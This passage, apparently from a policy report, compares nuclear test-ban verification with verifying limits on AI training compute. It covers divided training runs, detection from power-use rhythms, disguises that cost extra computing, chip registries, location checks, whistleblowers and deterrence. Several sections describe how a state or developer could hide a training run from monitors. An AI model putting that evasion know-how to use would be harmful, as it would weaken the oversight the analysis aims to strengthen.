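Inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of 13 sites within two years, but only 2,600 a year to find one of 131. If the developer can add extra memory to the chips, 10²⁵ FLOP requires 13 sites and 10²⁶ requires 131. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so either programme would be large but possible. Parshall optimistically assumes that every visit to a host reveals the hidden chips.

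The zero-yield standard bans every nuclear test, including those below the detection threshold, but the proposed treaty would allow a cluster of 16 H100s unless it was used together with other clusters. Rahman warns that a regulator who found such a site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run.

### Small runs combine, but small tests do not

A designer cannot learn how a 5 kt device performs from ten tests of 500 tonnes. Those tests may provide useful data about small explosions, but no calculation can combine their results into those of the larger test. A limit on the size of each explosion therefore limits what a country can learn, even if some tests go undetected.

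A limit on the size of each training site gives no such protection. The sites merge their changes into one set of parameters, so the finished model combines the training done at all of them. To enforce a training threshold, a monitor has to find most of the sites and show that they worked together, or keep track of enough chips to know that the threshold could not have been reached.

In Rahman's simulation, a divided run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model only as good as one trained with about a fifth as much computing in one place, mainly because the limited memory at a small site forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal. A cavity causes no comparable loss in a nuclear test, because it weakens the waves in the rock without reducing the device's yield.

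But dividing a training run, unlike decoupling a nuclear test, does not weaken the overall signal. Twenty small data centres together use at least as much electricity and need at least as many chips as one large one doing the same work. A monitor with national records of chips or power can therefore look for the total, even when no single site is conspicuous.

### How recognisable the activity is

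An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and an earthquake does not, so a distant observer can use seismic waves to tell them apart. Training has no comparable signature, since thousands of businesses run similar chips for other purposes. But seismic waves cannot show whether a small explosion was nuclear or chemical, so monitors of both activities can detect something without knowing whether it was illegal.

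Instruments at the site can detect more. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

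They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The only one that worked was to vary the work in each cycle by an extreme amount, which in small experiments required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart's earlier expectation that a determined government could confuse power measurements, but nobody has yet shown that they hold at a real data centre whose operator is trying to cheat.

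Electricity companies have found hidden users about the size of a divided training site without visiting every building. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate, with each site drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the amount its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Because this method detects stolen power, it would miss a training site whose host paid the bill.

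Internet traffic reveals even less. According to Rahman, a site can take part in a run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP while sending less than 40 megabits per second, below the average speed of an American home connection. The developer would encrypt the traffic and could vary its timing to make it look like ordinary use.

A state could also try to hide the heat by pumping it into a large body of water, as Wasil and colleagues mention. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines data centres on the seabed and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train the most advanced models. As with large cavities in hard rock, the engineering may be a greater obstacle than the monitoring.

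### How long monitors have

The waves from a nuclear test pass each station once. Analysts can search the recordings again years later, as Kitov did for June 2020, but they cannot stop the test. A training run lasts for weeks or months, so monitors get many chances to notice it and might end it before the model is finished.

Kimpson and colleagues found that the best disguise hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

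The developer can trade time against size, since fewer chips take longer to do the same work. The longest run worth starting is roughly

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance for a given price, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending. A longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman calculates that T is about four and a half months at present rates.

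A treaty that slowed progress would make longer runs worthwhile. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, Rahman expects T to rise to about two years. On Parshall's figures, a developer could then reach 10²⁵ FLOP with about 210 H100s, compared with about 1,100 if the run had to finish in four and a half months. The smaller project would use far fewer chips than the thousands for which Baker and colleagues designed their six layers. But it would have to stay secret for longer, and Rahman expects this to push some developers towards shorter runs.

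### How the requirements change

The yields that weapon designers need depend on physics and have changed little, while seismic networks have become much more sensitive. Nuclear tests have therefore mostly become easier to detect. In AI, better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so the training runs that monitors have to find keep getting smaller.

By Parshall's figures, if a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today took 10²⁵, the developer would need 13 hidden sites instead of 131, and inspectors would need to make about nine times as many visits. At a sixfold improvement a year, that tenfold reduction would take 15 months. After another tenfold reduction, two sites would be enough. By the same formula, inspectors would then have to make about 91,000 visits a year, covering more than three quarters of all possible hosts within two years.

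The pace depends partly on policy. Rahman assumes that training methods would improve by 50 percent a year under a strict treaty, and at that rate a tenfold reduction would take nearly six years. Governments would have to check for secret work on the banned research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for this, including ways to find covert projects, but ranks them only by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

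Monitoring of AI may improve too. The work on power measurement by Parshall and by Kimpson and colleagues appeared only in late 2026, and seismologists in 1958 underestimated what their field would achieve. But seismologists had decades to improve their methods, and what they were trying to detect hardly changed in that time.

### What can fill the gap

When seismic evidence on a nuclear test is inconclusive, governments can turn to intelligence and samples of radioactive xenon, and inspectors could search the site if the treaty were in force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Monitors of AI would have to rely more on chip records and on people.

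| Measure | Does it exist? | What it would catch | Weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Proposed | Chips sold or moved without a record | Old stock, smuggled chips and secret production |
| Location checks | Proposed, and would need more secure chips | Registered chips that move or stop answering | Engineers could fake a chip's replies |
| Whistleblower programmes | In other fields, such as finance | Any part of a secret project | Few, loyal or frightened staff |
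| Financial intelligence | For crimes such as money laundering | Unusual purchases of chips | Front companies and chips made at home |
| Inspections | For nuclear and chemical treaties | Unregistered chips and false records | Refusal, especially at military sites |

A chip registry is the most promising of these against divided training, because dividing a run increases the number of chips it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that chip production is easy to watch because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. If the registry covered every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before it began.

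Those older chips are a serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate leaves about a million chips unaccounted for, and Parshall's run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 2,100. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips and refuse to register those in military data centres.

Location checks would show whether registered chips stay where their owners say they are. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away. Several computers in different places can narrow down the location. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart say the main danger is that someone steals this key, because another device could then answer from somewhere else. An owner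 could also switch the chips off, but Rahman notes that many chips failing to respond would itself be a warning.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after the company agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Dividing a run among many sites increases the number of possible informants. Parshall estimates that 130 sites would keep one or two technicians busy with repairs alone, and electricians, internet providers and staff at the host businesses might also notice something. A private company could struggle to keep them all quiet, but a government could use military sites, threaten anyone who talked and block contact with foreign inspectors.

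Financial intelligence has a similar weakness. Banks already report suspicious transactions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring them to flag large purchases of AI hardware too. This could expose a company that bought chips through intermediaries, but it would reveal much less about a government that bought them through its own agencies or made them at home.

A government could also falsify the electricity grid data that Parshall's method relies on, so the method suits a country policing its own companies much better than one checking a rival.

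Inspections could settle many doubts if states allowed them, and Baker's history suggests that states can come to accept them in stages. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first missile agreements because it feared spying, but accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and later for long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for verifying AI, which governments can expand when they have the political will. The test ban is a less hopeful precedent. The CTBTO was able to build nearly all its monitoring stations without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, but it cannot inspect until the treaty does, and after 30 years that still has not happened.

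### What effective verification would require

Effective verification means catching every significant violation in time to respond. The National Research Council could apply this standard to nuclear tests because it knew roughly what a country could gain at each yield.

Nobody has a comparable account of what a developer gains at each level of training. Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect proof that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations would not show that it was safe. Missing a hidden run below 10²⁵ FLOP would matter little if every model of that size were harmless, but if such a model could help make a biological weapon or speed up AI research, a system that missed it would fail the standard, however many larger runs it caught.

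Governments would therefore need to test models trained just below the proposed limit, and repeat the tests as training methods improved. The tests should include models that have learned from larger ones and models that get extra computing time to work on each answer, since both can do more than expected from their training FLOP. Even then, a reassuring result could be wrong, because a test may fail to draw out an ability that a model has. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described the science of testing models as still in its early stages.

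Governments would also need to know how much time they would have to respond. A country needs years to turn test results into deployed weapons, but it can use an AI model as soon as training ends. Barnett notes that the largest freely available models take up only about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and that a government could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Monitors would therefore have to find a dangerous run before it finished.

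Parshall's target of a 95 percent chance within two years may therefore be too slow. With 131 hidden sites and the same steady rate of inspection, the chance of finding one would be about 52 percent after six months and 77 percent after a year. A developer who used more chips to finish in six months would have to hide more sites but would face fewer inspections.

The chance of detection also has to be high enough to deter. In Parshall's model, a rational developer cheats if

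P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the gain from a secret model were nine times the penalty, deterring the attempt would require at least a 90 percent chance of detection. A government that expected a decisive advantage over its rivals might make the attempt even if the chance of detection were higher. The required level of monitoring thus depends on how capable a model below the threshold could be, because that capability determines both the harm from a missed violation and how strongly others are tempted to try.
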